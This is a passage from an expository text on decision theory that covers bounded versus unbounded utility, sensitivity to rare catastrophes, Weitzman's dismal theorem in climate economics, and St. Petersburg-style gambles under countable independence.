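Toulet (1986) weakened completeness before Wakker did, and tried to include some acts of infinite expected utility. Wakker lists the problems that remained, among them how to define which acts "may be compared", how to treat an index unbounded in both directions, and how to keep the preference transitive. He suggests averaging the difference between two acts instead of subtracting their averages. This is appealing for the $1 and $2 tickets, because both averages are infinite but the difference is always a dollar.

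### Does monotone continuity neglect catastrophes?

In *The topology of fear* (2009), Graciela Chichilnisky makes a different objection, that monotone continuity makes choices insensitive to rare disasters. She starts from Arrow's example of three options: one cent, nothing, and one cent with a small risk of death. One cent is better than nothing, so monotone continuity requires one cent with the risk of death to be better than nothing too, if the risk is small enough. Arrow granted that this may sound outrageous at first.

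Chichilnisky calls a ranking *insensitive to rare events* if, for any two acts, there is a probability threshold such that changing the acts on events below it never affects how they rank. By her theorem, a ranking is insensitive in this sense if and only if it satisfies monotone continuity.

Even without monotone continuity, P6 implies the conclusion of Arrow's example, that the person accepts some risk of death for a cent. By P6, we can divide the states into finitely many parts so that the person still prefers the cent to nothing after we replace the cent with death on any one part. Savage accepted this, on the familiar ground that people will cross a street, at some risk of death, just to greet a friend.

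Chichilnisky instead adds a second term to expected utility. The value of an act is then γ times its expected utility plus 1 − γ times the integral of its utility under a finitely additive measure that assigns zero to every bounded set of states. If the states are numbers, this integral might be the limit of the act's utility as the state goes to infinity.

Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that death occurs in all states above i. The second term then gives death a weight of 10%, even if i is so large that these states have a probability of one in a trillion. But if death occurs only in a set of states between 0 and 1 with the same probability, the second term gives it no weight, and the person accepts the risk for a cent if death is worth minus ten billion cents. Two equally improbable deaths can therefore affect the ranking very differently, depending only on the states in which they occur. Jackpots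 in the states above i get the same extra weight.

Both terms are averages, so their weighted sum is also an average, under a single finitely additive probability. Savage's method, which infers probabilities from bets, gives this person a probability of at least 10% for "above i", for every i. They would rather win $100 if the state is above i than win it with a 9% chance in the ordinary states, so their bets imply that they do not think the catastrophe is rare.

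The theorem depends on Chichilnisky's assumption that utility is bounded. Under monotone continuity, how small the event must be can depend on the bad outcome c, whereas insensitivity to rare events requires one probability threshold that works for every outcome. Suppose a person with u(x) = x prefers a sure $2 to a sure $1. They still prefer the $2 with a risk of losing $1 million if that risk is below about one in a million. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, the risk has to be below about one in a trillion. For any positive probability, some loss is large enough to reverse the preference, so this person is sensitive to rare events. They nevertheless satisfy monotone continuity on all acts with finite expected utility.

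For the extra dollar, a person with the bounded index x/(|x| + 100) would accept any risk below about 0.95% of losing any sum, however large. Someone who wants the size of a catastrophe to matter at every probability can keep monotone continuity and choose an index that is unbounded below, but then cannot be required to rank acts whose expected loss is infinite.

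## Power utility and catastrophic loss: an unbounded index in climate economics

For choices about consumption over long periods, economists usually replace exponential utility with *power utility*. For consumption c above zero and a positive number η, it is

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η),

or log c if η = 1. The number η is the person's *relative risk aversion*, −c × u″(c)/u′(c), which is the same at every level of consumption. Someone with η = 2, for example, is indifferent between keeping their present consumption and an even chance of doubling it or losing a third of it, whether they are rich or poor.

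| η | Example | As c grows | As c approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 2√c | unbounded above | approaches 0 |
| 1 | log c | unbounded above | unbounded below |
| above 1 | −1/c | approaches 0 | unbounded below |

No value of η makes the index bounded. *Economics meets statistics* (Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues, 2013) reports that many climate economists, including William Nordhaus, choose η = 2 and write the index as 1 − 1/c. Others choose η = 1. Both indices fall without limit as consumption approaches zero.

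### A gamble with small stakes

Let c = 1 stand for an income of $50,000 a year, and suppose a gamble leaves a person with 2⁻ⁿ of that income with probability 2⁻ⁿ. They receive $25,000 half the time, $12,500 a quarter of the time, and so on. The average is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, or about $16,667.

Under the index 1 − 1/c, outcome n has utility 1 − 2ⁿ and contributes 2⁻ⁿ − 1 to the expected utility. The contributions approach −1 as n grows, so their sum is minus infinity. The gamble is a St. Petersburg game in reverse, with utilities unbounded below, and it never pays more than $25,000.

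The value is finite if income has a floor, but it depends heavily on where the floor is.

| Lowest possible income | Sure income exactly as good as the gamble |
|---|---|
| $49 | $4,545 |
| 5 cents | $2,381 |
| 0.005 cents | $1,613 |

All the incomes in the left-hand column are too low to live on, yet the choice between them changes the gamble's value by almost two thirds. A weight function that grows near zero, such as 1 + 1/c, would exclude the gamble from the domain, but a limit on average consumption would not.

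### Ryan, Arrow and Fishburn

Economists were already using unbounded utility indices in applied work in the 1970s. In 1974 the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published a comment by T. M. Ryan on whether this was justified, with a response by Kenneth Arrow. Peter Fishburn joined the exchange in 1976 with *Unbounded Utility Functions in Expected Utility Theory*. Ikefuji and colleagues describe the question as how to trade a wider choice of utility functions against a narrower choice of probability distributions.

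Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reports Arrow's result that if the index is increasing, concave and bounded below, every lottery with a finite average payoff has a finite expected utility. Concavity rules out an expected utility of +∞ for such lotteries, and the lower bound rules out −∞. The slope of the index at zero may be infinite, as it is for the square root.

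Arrow's condition allows exactly the values of η below 1, so it excludes Bernoulli's logarithm and the index 1 − 1/c. Fishburn's 1975 axioms allow both, but only on a domain without lotteries like the one above, and someone may well face such a lottery, since its outcomes are all modest.

Shapley (1976), in *Lotteries and Menus*, thought the St. Petersburg paradox was beside the point, because a version of the game with bounded utilities still makes ranking by average payoff look absurd. If the game stops after 1,000 tosses, for instance, its average payoff is about $1,000, and hardly anyone would pay that much for a ticket. Shapley also distinguished unbounded utilities from "unbelievably large, but mathematically bounded utilities". Climate economists later encountered the same distinction.

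### Fat tails in log consumption

If η is above 1, power utility of consumption is exponential utility of log consumption, with b = η − 1. Its expected value is therefore finite when log consumption is normally distributed. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that this result is fragile. ("CRRA" stands for constant relative risk aversion.) A Student-t distribution looks much like the normal near its centre, but its tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. If log consumption has a Student-t distribution, expected utility is minus infinity for every η above 1 and plus infinity for every η below 1. There is often too little data to tell which of the two distributions is correct.

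Suppose that a person with η = 2 has a median income of $50,000, and that log income has a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, scaled so that typical deviations are about 10%. As income falls, the probability density at first falls faster than the disutility rises, and their product starts to grow only below about 84 cents a year. Incomes below that point contribute as much to expected disutility as all higher incomes combined only if the range extends down to about a trillionth of a trillionth of the median. Expected utility is therefore minus infinity because the utility function assigns very different values to incomes that are all effectively zero.

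Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, keep power utility and change the distribution. They multiply the normal density by a polynomial, which gives more weight to extreme outcomes but leaves expected utility finite for every η, because the product still shrinks faster than any exponential. Fitted to monthly US consumption spending from 1961 to 2011, this distribution matched the extremes better than the normal did, though it still understated them. Expected utility stays finite only because the method assumes thin tails beyond the range of the data, where that assumption cannot be tested.

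### The dismal theorem

Fat tails can also come from uncertainty about how variable consumption is. Weitzman (2009) bases his argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* on this uncertainty.

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a time roughly two centuries ahead. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, net of all damage from climate change, is C. Marginal utility is C^(−η), so a person would give up β times the average of C^(−η) units of consumption today for one more guaranteed unit in the future, where β is a discount factor. Weitzman uses this amount to measure how much uncertainty about C matters.

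Let log C = μ + sZ, where Z is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1. The scale s is analogous to *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

1. If Z is normal and the person knows s, the price is β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
2. In fact the person doesn't know s. They start with a probability density proportional to s^(−k) and update it on n observations. For large s, the updated density shrinks like s^(−(n+k)).
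3. The expected price is the average of the prices in step 1, weighted by this density. An exponential of s² outgrows any power of s, so the average is infinite.

With η = 2 and n + k = 10, the factor exp(2s²) is about 7 at s = 1, 3,000 at s = 2, 66 million at s = 3 and 79 trillion at s = 4. Weighted by s⁻¹⁰, these values become about 7, 3, 1,100 and 75 million. More observations delay this growth but cannot prevent it. Other shocks give the same result, because uncertainty about s alone gives log C a power-law tail.

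The infinite price comes from how steep the index is near zero, and it does not require an index that is unbounded below. It arises whenever relative risk aversion stays above some positive number all the way down to zero. This is true of the square root, which meets Arrow's condition.

Weitzman thought climate change was a case of this kind. He combined 22 published studies of climate sensitivity with an estimate of the greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, and put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

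To get a finite price, Weitzman introduced a floor D on consumption, below which people die. He derived D from λ, the rate at which a person trades consumption for risk of death. If λ is 100, a person requires about 1% more consumption to accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of dying. Studies of everyday risks suggest a value near 100, but Weitzman expected the right value for the end of civilisation to be much higher.

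With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), and a person would give up the fraction qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to remove a probability q of catastrophe. The table uses q = 0.5%.

| λ | Floor, as a share of present consumption | Share of consumption the person would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | about 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure himself. His *dismal theorem* is that the price of future consumption grows without limit as λ does, however many observations the person has. But for any fixed λ, enough observations bring the price to its true value. Since nobody knows λ for a whole civilisation, he concludes that no amount of data we can expect to have makes the answer reliable.

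He anticipated the reply that one should bound the index. He argued that this replaces infinity with a large number that depends on a bound we don't understand. The table supports his argument. With the floor in place and η = 2, the index is bounded and continuous, so the person satisfies weak continuity as well as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They may still give up most of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% risk, which illustrates Shapley's distinction.

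### An infinite price for the first unit

An infinite price for one more unit doesn't mean that a person would spend everything. Millner attributes this criticism to John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and to Larry Karp. The price is infinite only for the first, infinitesimally small unit and falls as the person sets more aside.

Suppose future consumption c is the small-stakes gamble, η = 2 and there is no discounting. The price of the first sure unit of future consumption is infinite because the average of 1/c² is infinite. But if the person can move consumption to the future with certainty, it is best to move about 37% of it. Moving any amount guarantees a minimum future consumption, which makes expected utility finite.

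Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can make such a transfer. No climate policy guarantees a minimum level of consumption in two hundred years, and carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that catastrophe remains conceivable under many policies. So he instead models spending as changing the probabilities of different temperatures.

Suppose consumption falls like T^(−γ) at high temperatures T, and their probability density falls like T^(−g). For η above 1, the disutility grows like T^(γ(η−1)), so expected utility is finite only if g is greater than 1 + γ(η − 1). Spending on abatement helps by raising g. Nordhaus's model has γ = 2, and a simple model of climate feedbacks by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker gives g = 2, so η must be below 1.5. With the same g, Weitzman's later damage estimate, in which γ is about 6.7, requires η below 1.15. If abatement cannot raise g far enough,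 expected utility is minus infinity under every policy, and the criticism no longer helps.

### Are the tails fat?

Other critics reject the fat tails. Roe and Baker's model gives the distribution of warming once the climate has fully adjusted, but if climate sensitivity is high, full adjustment takes extremely long. In a model that includes this delay, warming by any given date has an upper limit.

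Millner finds this physically reasonable but thinks it doesn't rescue power utility. The usual damage formulas leave some consumption at every temperature, even if the planet's average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some finite temperature, and that temperature has any chance of occurring, expected utility is minus infinity for every η of 1 or more, even if the distribution has no tail. A person with this index treats zero consumption as the cautious person treats death, so their preferences violate the Archimedean axiom if the domain includes that outcome.

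Millner also questions Weitzman's starting density for s, which follows from the assumption that the beliefs of someone who knows nothing about s shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement. He sees no good reason to apply this assumption to consumption growth. A rival principle, maximum entropy, gives a density that shrinks exponentially. He says that this makes the tails of log C thin, but that is true only under his definition of a fat tail as one that shrinks as a power. Step 3 of Weitzman's argument still works if Z is normal, since exp(η²s²/2) also outgrows any simple exponential. To block this step, the starting density would have to shrink at least about as fast as a normal curve, which amounts to a confident belief that s is not large.

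### Changing the index instead

Millner concludes that only the third kind of criticism survives, the one about how the utility function behaves at low consumption. Ikefuji and colleagues work out the conditions this function must meet for an analysis to be safe under any distribution.

- Expected utility is finite for all distributions if and only if the index is bounded.
- If relative risk aversion never falls below some positive number, the price of future consumption is infinite for every fat-tailed risk to log consumption.
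- Suppose that relative risk aversion never falls as consumption rises, and that absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, never rises. Then the price is finite for all distributions if and only if the integral of −u″/u′ from zero up to some positive amount is finite.

The integral in the last condition is the logarithm of the ratio of marginal utility at zero to marginal utility at the upper end, so the condition is equivalent to finite marginal utility at zero. Exponential utility, which is bounded on positive consumption, satisfies all the conditions there. So does what they call Pareto utility, a power function of the sum of consumption and a constant. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2015) gives the general conditions.

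Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, give an example between the two cases. If u(c) = c(1 − log c) for small c, then as c falls to zero, relative risk aversion also falls to zero, but marginal utility, −log c, still grows without bound. The price then depends on the average of −log C, which is finite if log C has a Student-t distribution with more than one degree of freedom, but infinite under some distributions with fatter tails.

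Arrow and Priebsch take the infinite value of some lotteries as a reason to bound the index both above and below. A bounded index cannot have constant relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion stayed at 1 or more all the way down to zero consumption, the index would fall at least as fast as a logarithm and be unbounded below. If it stayed at 1 or less at all high levels of consumption, the index would be unbounded above. Relative risk aversion must therefore be below 1 somewhere near zero and above 1 at some high levels. For example, the bounded index x/(x + 100) has relative risk aversion 2x/(x + 100), which is close to 0 for the very poor, 1 at $100 and close to 2 for the rich.

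This makes the very poor almost indifferent to risk. Someone with that index and only a dollar left would value a double-or-nothing bet on it at 99 cents, whereas a person with power utility and η = 2 would prefer any positive sum to the bet. Neither preference seems quite right for someone whose last dollar buys their last meal, and evidence from ordinary incomes is of little help in judging which is closer.

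Millner prefers an index proportional to −(ν + c/η)^(1−η), with η above 1 and ν positive, which has a finite value and a finite slope at c = 0. In his example, with η = 4 and very fat tails, the price of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1 and hardly changes after that, so he suggests values of ν above 1. But relative risk aversion at present consumption is 1/(ν + 1/η), which is below 1 for every such ν, whereas Weitzman considered 2 plausible. The price is stable partly because the index assumes that people are less averse to risk at ordinary levels of consumption.

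Millner adds that, with a bounded index, sufficiently rare events do not affect the ranking of two policies. How rare they must be depends on the bound. In Weitzman's model with λ = 1,000, a person would still give up half of their consumption to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk.

Ikefuji and colleagues also object to Weitzman on other grounds. They find an infinite price not credible, because nobody spends everything to stop dikes from bursting or asteroids from hitting the Earth. This counts against pure power utility but not against a floor, under which the price is finite. They also think we can learn the parameters Weitzman considered unknowable by translating them into quantities that experts can judge, such as the probability of a catastrophe. In their climate model, small and reasonable changes to these parameters barely alter the best policy. That is reassuring if the experts roughly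 agree, but it doesn't address disagreement by a factor of ten, which in Weitzman's example moves the answer from 33% to 83%.

### Bounded people and an unbounded society

A society's utility index can be unbounded even if each person's index is bounded. In Millner's example, everyone consumes the same amount c, and a person's utility is −(v + c)^(−φ), where v is a positive constant and φ varies from person to person. Each index is bounded because a person's utility is never below −v^(−φ). If v = 0.1 and φ follows a gamma distribution with mean 2 and variance 2, total utility is minus infinity whenever consumption is about 27% of its present level or lower, because the rare people with very high φ outweigh everyone else in the sum.

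The result depends on how we compare utility across people. In Millner's units, the most risk-averse people can have enormous disutility near zero consumption. If we rescale each person's index to run from 0 at zero consumption to 1 at unlimited consumption, the total is bounded too. A common bound across people is therefore a further assumption that doesn't follow from any axiom about one person's preferences.

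Weitzman's model also leaves out the effect of a catastrophe on the number of people. The value of a future is implicitly the average utility of whoever is alive, so it falls without limit as the survivors become poorer, even if very few of them remain. Millner recommends subtracting a fixed *critical level* from average utility and multiplying the result by the population. The critical level is the utility at which one more life makes the world neither better nor worse.

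This dampens the effect of catastrophes. Suppose that utility is A − 1/c for some constant A, that the critical level is α, and that the population shrinks in proportion to consumption, so that c is also the population as a share of its present size. The value of a future is then c(A − α) − 1, which approaches −1 instead of minus infinity as consumption falls to zero. If η is above 2, the value still falls to minus infinity, because disutility grows faster than the population shrinks.

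## Admitting gambles of infinite value: what has to be given up

Wakker would not require a person with an unbounded utility index to rank the St. Petersburg gamble. But the gamble seems easy to compare with a sure $10, and someone who thinks they might face it will want to be able to choose. Suppose instead that a person keeps the index u(x) = x and ranks the gamble, giving up the Archimedean axiom.

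Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe such a person, Lin, who ranks simple lotteries by average payoff. She also respects a strict form of dominance on all lotteries, preferring one gamble to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. She therefore prefers a St. Petersburg ticket to each of its truncations, and so to every sure sum.

Yet no sure thing is exactly as good as the St. Petersburg ticket. Suppose Lin would not give up her marriage for any sum of money. The ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, so by dominance she prefers her marriage to the ticket. Anything she could have for certain is either no better than some sum of money, and so worse than the ticket, or better than every sum, and so better than the ticket. Russell and Isaacs contrast this gap, which nobody could fill, with an ordinary one. No coin is worth a sixth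 of a dollar, but a mint could make one, and Lin would find it as good as a ticket that pays $1 if a die lands on six.

### Better than itself

*Countable independence* is Blackwell and Girshick's condition on mixtures of countably many lotteries. If we replace each lottery in such a mixture with one that is at least as good, and at least one replacement with positive weight is strictly better than the original, the mixture becomes better.

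Lin violates this condition. Call her ticket S.

1. S is a mixture of sure sums, with weight 1/2 on $2, 1/4 on $4, 1/8 on $8 and so on.
2. S is also a mixture of copies of itself with the same weights, because mixing a lottery with itself changes nothing.
3. Lin prefers S to $2, to $4 and to every other prize.
4. By countable independence, the mixture in step 2 is better than the mixture in step 1, so S is better than S.

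The forum essay *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* reaches the same contradiction without assuming that the preference is complete or transitive. It needs only a sequence of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. For Lin, these could be $1, $3, $9, $27, .... Suppose a lottery pays nothing with probability 1/2, $1 with probability 1/4, $3 with probability 1/8, and so on, and we replace each outcome with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize. A coin flip for $1 is better than nothing, a coin flip for $3 is better than a sure $1, and so on, so countable independence makes the new lottery better. But the new lottery pays nothing with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, $1 with probability 1/4, $3 with probability 1/8, and so on, so it is the original lottery, which would have to be better than itself.

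### A wasted trip to Long Beach

Countable independence is less familiar than the axioms of earlier sections, and Lin might reject it. Russell and Isaacs reply that she will then lose money in a way she could have foreseen. In their story, Lin holds ticket A. A seller in Long Beach offers her $100 and ticket B, for a separate game with its own coin, in exchange for A. The round trip costs $50.

1. If Lin goes and swaps, she ends up with B and a gain of $50. A and B offer the same prizes with the same chances, so she prefers this to staying at home with A. She sets off.
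2. On the doorstep, she learns that B's first head came on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16. The swap would now bring her $116.
3. Nobody has tossed A's coin yet, and she values A above every sure sum. She keeps it and goes home, $50 poorer.

Any other result for B would have caused the same loss, because B always pays a finite sum. By doing what seems best at each step, Lin is sure to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home. The loss could also be larger. If the fare were $1 million and the seller added $2 million, she would lose $1 million.

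Valuing A and B differently does not solve the problem, because if B plus $50 is no better than A, then A plus $50 is better than B, and the same argument applies with the tickets exchanged. Limiting the prizes would solve it. If the bank could pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, A would be worth $41, and Lin would take the $116.

Lin could try to plan around her own change of mind. In a second story, the seller is coming to tell her what A pays and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She can avoid the meeting by paying $50. Lin foresees that, whatever A pays, she will accept the offer and end up with B minus $100. That is worse than A minus $50, so she pays. She has paid $50 to avoid free information, even though she could have had the meeting, refused the offer and kept A without paying anything.

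She could also decide in advance to swap in Long Beach and stick to the decision even when it looks bad. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up on decision theory for every choice except one.

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius has a version of the argument that does not involve losing money. Suppose a friend with the same beliefs and values as Lin has seen B's result but may only advise her. The friend will certainly advise her to keep A. Lin knows this, yet she prefers to commit to the swap before the friend speaks. Either she ignores the advice of someone who shares all her values and knows more, or she makes a decision she can foresee regretting. A person whose options all have finite expected utility never has this problem, because free information never has negative value for such a person, as I. J. Good proved in 1966.

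### Does the argument prove too much?

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rationality does not require people to avoid dominated options in infinite cases. If someone may name any sum of money and receive it, every choice is worse than some other, so choosing a dominated option cannot be a fault. Russell and Isaacs answer that Lin's case is different, because she has only a few strategies and none of them dominates staying at home.

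Arntzenius and his co-authors also compare a person's earlier and later selves to two players in a game, each of whom acts reasonably although the result is bad for both. On this view, Lin does nothing wrong at home or on the doorstep. Russell and Isaacs point out that this defence would work equally well in finite cases. People who violate ordinary independence, as Allais's subjects do, can also end up with dominated strategies or pay to avoid information, so anyone who excuses Lin on these grounds must excuse them too.

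This argument has force against someone who accepts independence because violating it leads to foreseeable losses. Russell and Isaacs concede that some other defences of independence, such as appeals to long-run results, don't extend so easily to infinite lists. Someone who relies on those defences can accept the finite condition and reject the countable one.

### What countable independence permits

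Countable independence does not require the utility index to be a bounded real number. Russell and Isaacs prove that these conditions are equivalent for complete and transitive preferences over countable lotteries.

- The preference satisfies countable independence.
- We can add new outcomes, if necessary, so that every lottery is exactly as good as some outcome, and the enlarged preference still satisfies ordinary independence and dominance.
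- The preference satisfies ordinary independence, and there is no endless sequence of lotteries each at least twice as good as the one before. (A lottery is at least twice as good as another, relative to some baseline, if a coin flip between it and the baseline is at least as good as the other for certain.)
- A list of bounded real-valued utilities, compared in order as in Hausner's theorem, represents the preference.

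To get from the first condition to the second, we add every lottery to the set of outcomes. Multiplying the probabilities then reduces a lottery over lotteries to an ordinary lottery, and countable independence ensures that dominance still holds.

The lists come from Russell (2020), *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*. They may be infinitely long, and each entry lies between −1 and 1. The cautious person who puts safety before money needs only two entries, so their preference satisfies countable independence even though it violates the Archimedean axiom. Lin's preference does not satisfy countable independence. Adding the Archimedean axiom leaves a single entry, the bounded index that Blackwell and Girshick obtained.

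Russell therefore calls the usual demand for a bounded real index "an overreaction". James Joyce had argued that giving any gamble infinite utility violates dominance, because a sure infinite good and a chance of one would both be worth ∞. Russell and Isaacs attribute this problem to the use of the symbol ∞. If utilities are instead lists of numbers, a sure infinite good can have 1 as its first entry and an even chance of it 1/2, so the sure good ranks higher.

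But allowing infinite values does not solve the problem with an index like Lin's. If the cautious person could win any sum of money and ranked equally safe lotteries by average payoff, they would face the same problem whenever their life was not at risk. Countable independence requires every entry in the list to be bounded, so it constrains finite goods much as a bounded index does.

The axiom also limits how infinite goods can be ranked. Suppose each outcome in an endless sequence is infinitely better than the one before, so that any chance of it, however small, is preferable to getting the earlier one for certain. A lottery that gives every outcome some positive probability is then better than each of them, because it includes a chance of the next, and this leads to the same contradiction as S. A person may therefore give today's happiness infinite priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over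 the next day's, and so on, but may not give each later day infinite priority over the one before. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and defend it only as a consequence of the axiom.

### Leaving some gambles unranked

Someone who wants to keep an unbounded utility function might refuse to compare gambles that have no finite expected utility. One common proposal makes any two gambles with infinite expected utility incomparable. It therefore does not rank a St. Petersburg ticket with an extra dollar on every prize above an ordinary one, even though the first pays more however the coin lands.

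A more careful proposal keeps dominance, which settles that case but leaves many others open. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek's Pasadena game pays $2 if the first head comes on toss one, costs the player $2 if it comes on toss two, pays $2.67 on toss three, costs $4 on toss four, and so on. The contributions to the average payoff are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which add up to about 69 cents in that order but can add up to any number if reordered. Nothing said so far settles whether a person should pay 50 cents to play.

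If gains and losses are both unbounded, even a partial ranking of gambles has problems. The forum essay constructs a game with alternating gains and losses, which we can state in dollars.

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Payoff | +$1 | −$3 | +$9 | −$27 | +$81 |

Suppose one adviser sees the result and reveals only which pair of tosses contains the first head: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on. The game's average payoff is −33 cents given tosses 1–2, −$3 given tosses 3–4, and worse for every later pair. A second adviser groups the tosses as 1, 2–3, 4–5 and so on, and reveals only which group contains the first head. The averages are then +$1, +$1, +$9 and rising. So the game is worse than nothing whatever the first adviser reveals, but better than nothing whatever the second reveals. A person must therefore reject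 the principle that a mixture of lotteries, each better than nothing, is better than nothing. The argument assumes neither completeness nor transitivity.

### Assuming the gamble away

Richard Jeffrey thought that anyone who offered the St. Petersburg gamble must be lying, since nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, replies that the average payoff can be infinite even if the bank is unreliable. If the chance that it pays the prize for a first head on toss n is only 1/n, the average payoff is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is still infinite. The average is finite only if the chance of payment falls faster than this. With a chance of 1/n², it is about $1.64. Goodsell adds that the prizes might not be money. If value grows with the number of happy lives, Jeffrey's reply requires the number of lives to have a finite average. Decision theory gives no reason to expect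 that, just as it gives no reason to expect any particular average mass of gold in the universe.

Martin Smith and Frank Hong give another reason to reject the infinite average. They hold that whatever a person knows has probability 1, and that we know in advance that a fair coin won't land tails a hundred times in a row. Goodsell replies with the example of a dart thrown at a board. Either the dart is certain to land on one of finitely many points, which is hard to believe, or infinitely many separate regions each have some positive probability. In the second case, a gamble that pays $1/p if the dart lands in a region of probability p has an infinite average payoff.

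A person could instead ignore all sufficiently small chances, but this violates ordinary independence. Suppose someone ignores any chance below 1 in 1,000 and prefers a 1 in 600 chance of $1 million to a sure $100. If a coin flip decides whether they receive the chosen option or nothing, the chance of $1 million falls to 1 in 1,200, so they ignore it and choose the even chance of $100.

### Three tickets with the same odds

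Giving S an infinite value can cause trouble even without countable independence, though it seems natural. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2009 that an unbounded index conflicts with the rule that two gambles with the same chances of the same prizes are equally good. Two of the tickets we need to see why come from Goodsell's account of the two-envelope paradox, a puzzle closely related to Lin's.

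Ticket Y pays the winnings of a St. Petersburg game that starts at the second toss. Ticket F pays the winnings of a game that starts at the first toss, so it pays $2 if that toss is heads and twice what Y pays if it is tails. Ticket G is F with heads and tails exchanged on the first toss.

| First toss | F pays | G pays | F and G together pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $2 | 2Y | 2Y + $2 |
| Tails | 2Y | $2 | 2Y + $2 |

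Each ticket pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4 and so on, so by the rule all three are equally good. Suppose also that if two gambles are equally good, gaining one and losing the other is exactly as good as no change.

1. F minus Y is then as good as nothing, and so is Y minus G.
2. These two differences are therefore equally good, so gaining the first and losing the second is also as good as nothing.
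3. But F − Y − (Y − G) = F + G − 2Y, which is a sure $2.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane keep the principle about differences and give up the rule that equal odds mean equal value. In *When No Price Is Right* (2022), they and two co-authors assign such gambles infinite values, using a nonstandard utility function to represent preferences that violate the Archimedean axiom. Unlike a single ∞, an infinite number N is smaller than N + 1, so adding a dollar to every prize raises a gamble's value. For the gambles in the table, if values add up across tickets, F and G together are worth $2 more than two Ys, so at least one of them must be worth at least a dollar more than Y. The drawback is that a person then pays extra for a ticket that differs from Y only in which tosses decide the prize.

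Herzberg allows sure outcomes to have infinite value, which leads to the more familiar problem of Pascal's wager, where the slightest chance of salvation outweighs any worldly good.

### Giving up countable independence

Goodsell keeps the rule about equal odds and drops countable independence. The resulting theory keeps completeness, ordinary independence and dominance, and it allows an unbounded utility function. Goodsell proves that these axioms are consistent. A later version, *Decision theory unbound* (2024), presents the theory as evidence that unbounded utility is compatible with a satisfactory account of choice under risk.

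In this theory F and Y are equally good. But suppose a person learns that Y pays $8. F then pays $2 or $16 with equal chances, an average of $9, so F is worth a dollar more than Y. The same holds whatever Y pays. The person will therefore pay up to a dollar to exchange Y for F after learning Y's value but nothing beforehand, even though they know in advance that they will come to prefer F. Goodsell accepts this and holds that "better whatever I learn" does not imply "better" when there are infinitely many things one might learn.

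Goodsell admires the principle about differences because a slightly stronger version of it unifies much of decision theory, but thinks that giving up the rule about equal odds would be a greater loss. The theory therefore has to allow that F and G can each be as good as Y even though F and G together always pay $2 more than two Ys.

Goodsell also shows that the axioms do not imply expected utility even for lotteries with a finite average, and suggests that the most natural argument for expected utility uses countable independence. If we allow infinite values, we can extend a ranking like the earlier one, which gave extra credit for a fat tail, to all lotteries without violating dominance or ordinary independence. A person who satisfies Goodsell's axioms might therefore pay $3 for the tail-1 ticket, whose average payoff is $2.

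### What a bounded index does with large stakes

A person with a bounded index avoids every puzzle in this section, but becomes almost indifferent to scale when the outcomes are large enough. If the outcomes are numbers of lives saved, n, we can compare the unbounded index n with the bounded index n/(n + 1,000,000). For each index, the table gives the probability at which a gamble that saves either many people or nobody is exactly as good as saving 1,000 for certain.

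| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance needed with index n | Chance needed with the bounded index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 1,001 |

As with the earlier gambles for £M, because the index is bounded, the required chance never falls below a fixed level, here 1 in 1,001, however many people the gamble could save. This person would rather save 1,000 people for certain than accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving a trillion, although the gamble saves 500 million on average.

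The index also has odd consequences at high probabilities. The same person prefers saving a billion people for certain to a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call such views *timid*. They argue that these views tend to require implausibly extreme aversion to risk, and that a timid person's choice can depend on distant events that the person cannot affect. With this index, someone who can save 1,000 people for certain refuses a 1 in 600 chance of saving a million if nobody else has been saved. The same person accepts that gamble if a billion others have already been saved elsewhere, because the required chance has dropped to about 1 in 999.

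Goodsell adapts an example from Vann McGee that compares two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives either a world with one happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar, or a world in which 100n people are born but all except n die painlessly as babies. The second gives either the same solitary person without the chocolate or a world in which all 100n people live happily. If the index is bounded and n is large enough, the first gamble is better. Suppose the chocolate adds a thousandth as much utility as a single life does at the start of the scale. With the index above, a quadrillion is large enough for n, and the bar then adds more utility than 99 quadrillion further lives.

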